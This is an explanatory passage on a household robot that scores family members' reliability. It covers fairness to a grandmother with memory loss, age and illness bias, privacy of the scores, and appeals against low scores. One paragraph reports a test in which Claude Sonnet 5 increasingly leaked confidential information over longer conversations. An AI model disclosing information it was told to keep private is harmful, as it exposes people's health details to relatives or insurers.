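Suppose the grandmother answers ten questions about the day's events and gets only four right. Her weight becomes negative, so the robot would treat her "no" as evidence for "yes", as if she were a tricker in the sticker game. But someone who was guessing would get four or fewer right 38% of the time. A designer could set negative weights to zero unless there is evidence that the person means to mislead. This would sometimes discard useful information, but it would avoid treating illness as deceit.

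It can be fair for a robot to doubt a woman with memory loss about whether she has taken her tablet, because believing her might lead it to give her a second dose. It becomes unfair when the robot also doubts her on subjects where she is reliable, which may include events of forty years ago, or on things she knows better than anyone else, such as whether she is in pain. Scoring her reliability separately for each subject would help, and no score should apply to her wishes.

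OpenAI tells its models not to show preference based on demographic details or protected traits when they help with decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. A robot that scores people's reliability could show such a preference by accident, giving its lowest scores to the oldest and sickest people in the house even if it never looks at anyone's age or diagnosis.

Role-based rules can also treat people differently by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A rule like this treats a careful 15-year-old the same as a careless one, but it is public and doesn't single anyone out for past mistakes.

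### Records of individuals

A robot's table showing that a grandmother is right about the day's events 60% of the time, down from 85% last year, is close to a medical record. She may never have agreed to let the robot keep one. An insurer or a relative seeking control of her money might want to see it.

The robot could also reveal it in conversation. If the son asks why it checked the tablet box after his grandmother had answered, an honest explanation would tell him something about her health. Telling the robot to keep the scores secret might not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' test of confidential information, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth.

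Much of this risk comes from how the robot stores its records. It could keep a few counts instead of recordings, store them only in the house and delete old ones. Deleting old counts would also help it respond when people change. Fixed roles need less information, although the robot still has to recognize each person's face or voice. But without any record, it would have to check everything the grandmother says or risk acting on her mistakes.

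### Appealing a low score

A person with a low score has to persuade a robot that already discounts what they say. A low score can also sustain itself. If the robot stops acting on the grandmother's statements and doesn't check them, it never finds out when she was right. To avoid this, the robot could check some of her statements at random and use the results to update her score.

She also needs a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the robot believing her. The robot could show her the episodes the score is based on, so that she or someone helping her could point out that it had misheard her or trusted the wrong person. It should accept a correction if the evidence supports it, whoever makes it.

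A fixed rank is easier to challenge because a person chose it and can change it. But in many homes that person would be the mother, so a grandmother who objected to her own rank would have to appeal to the person she disagrees with.
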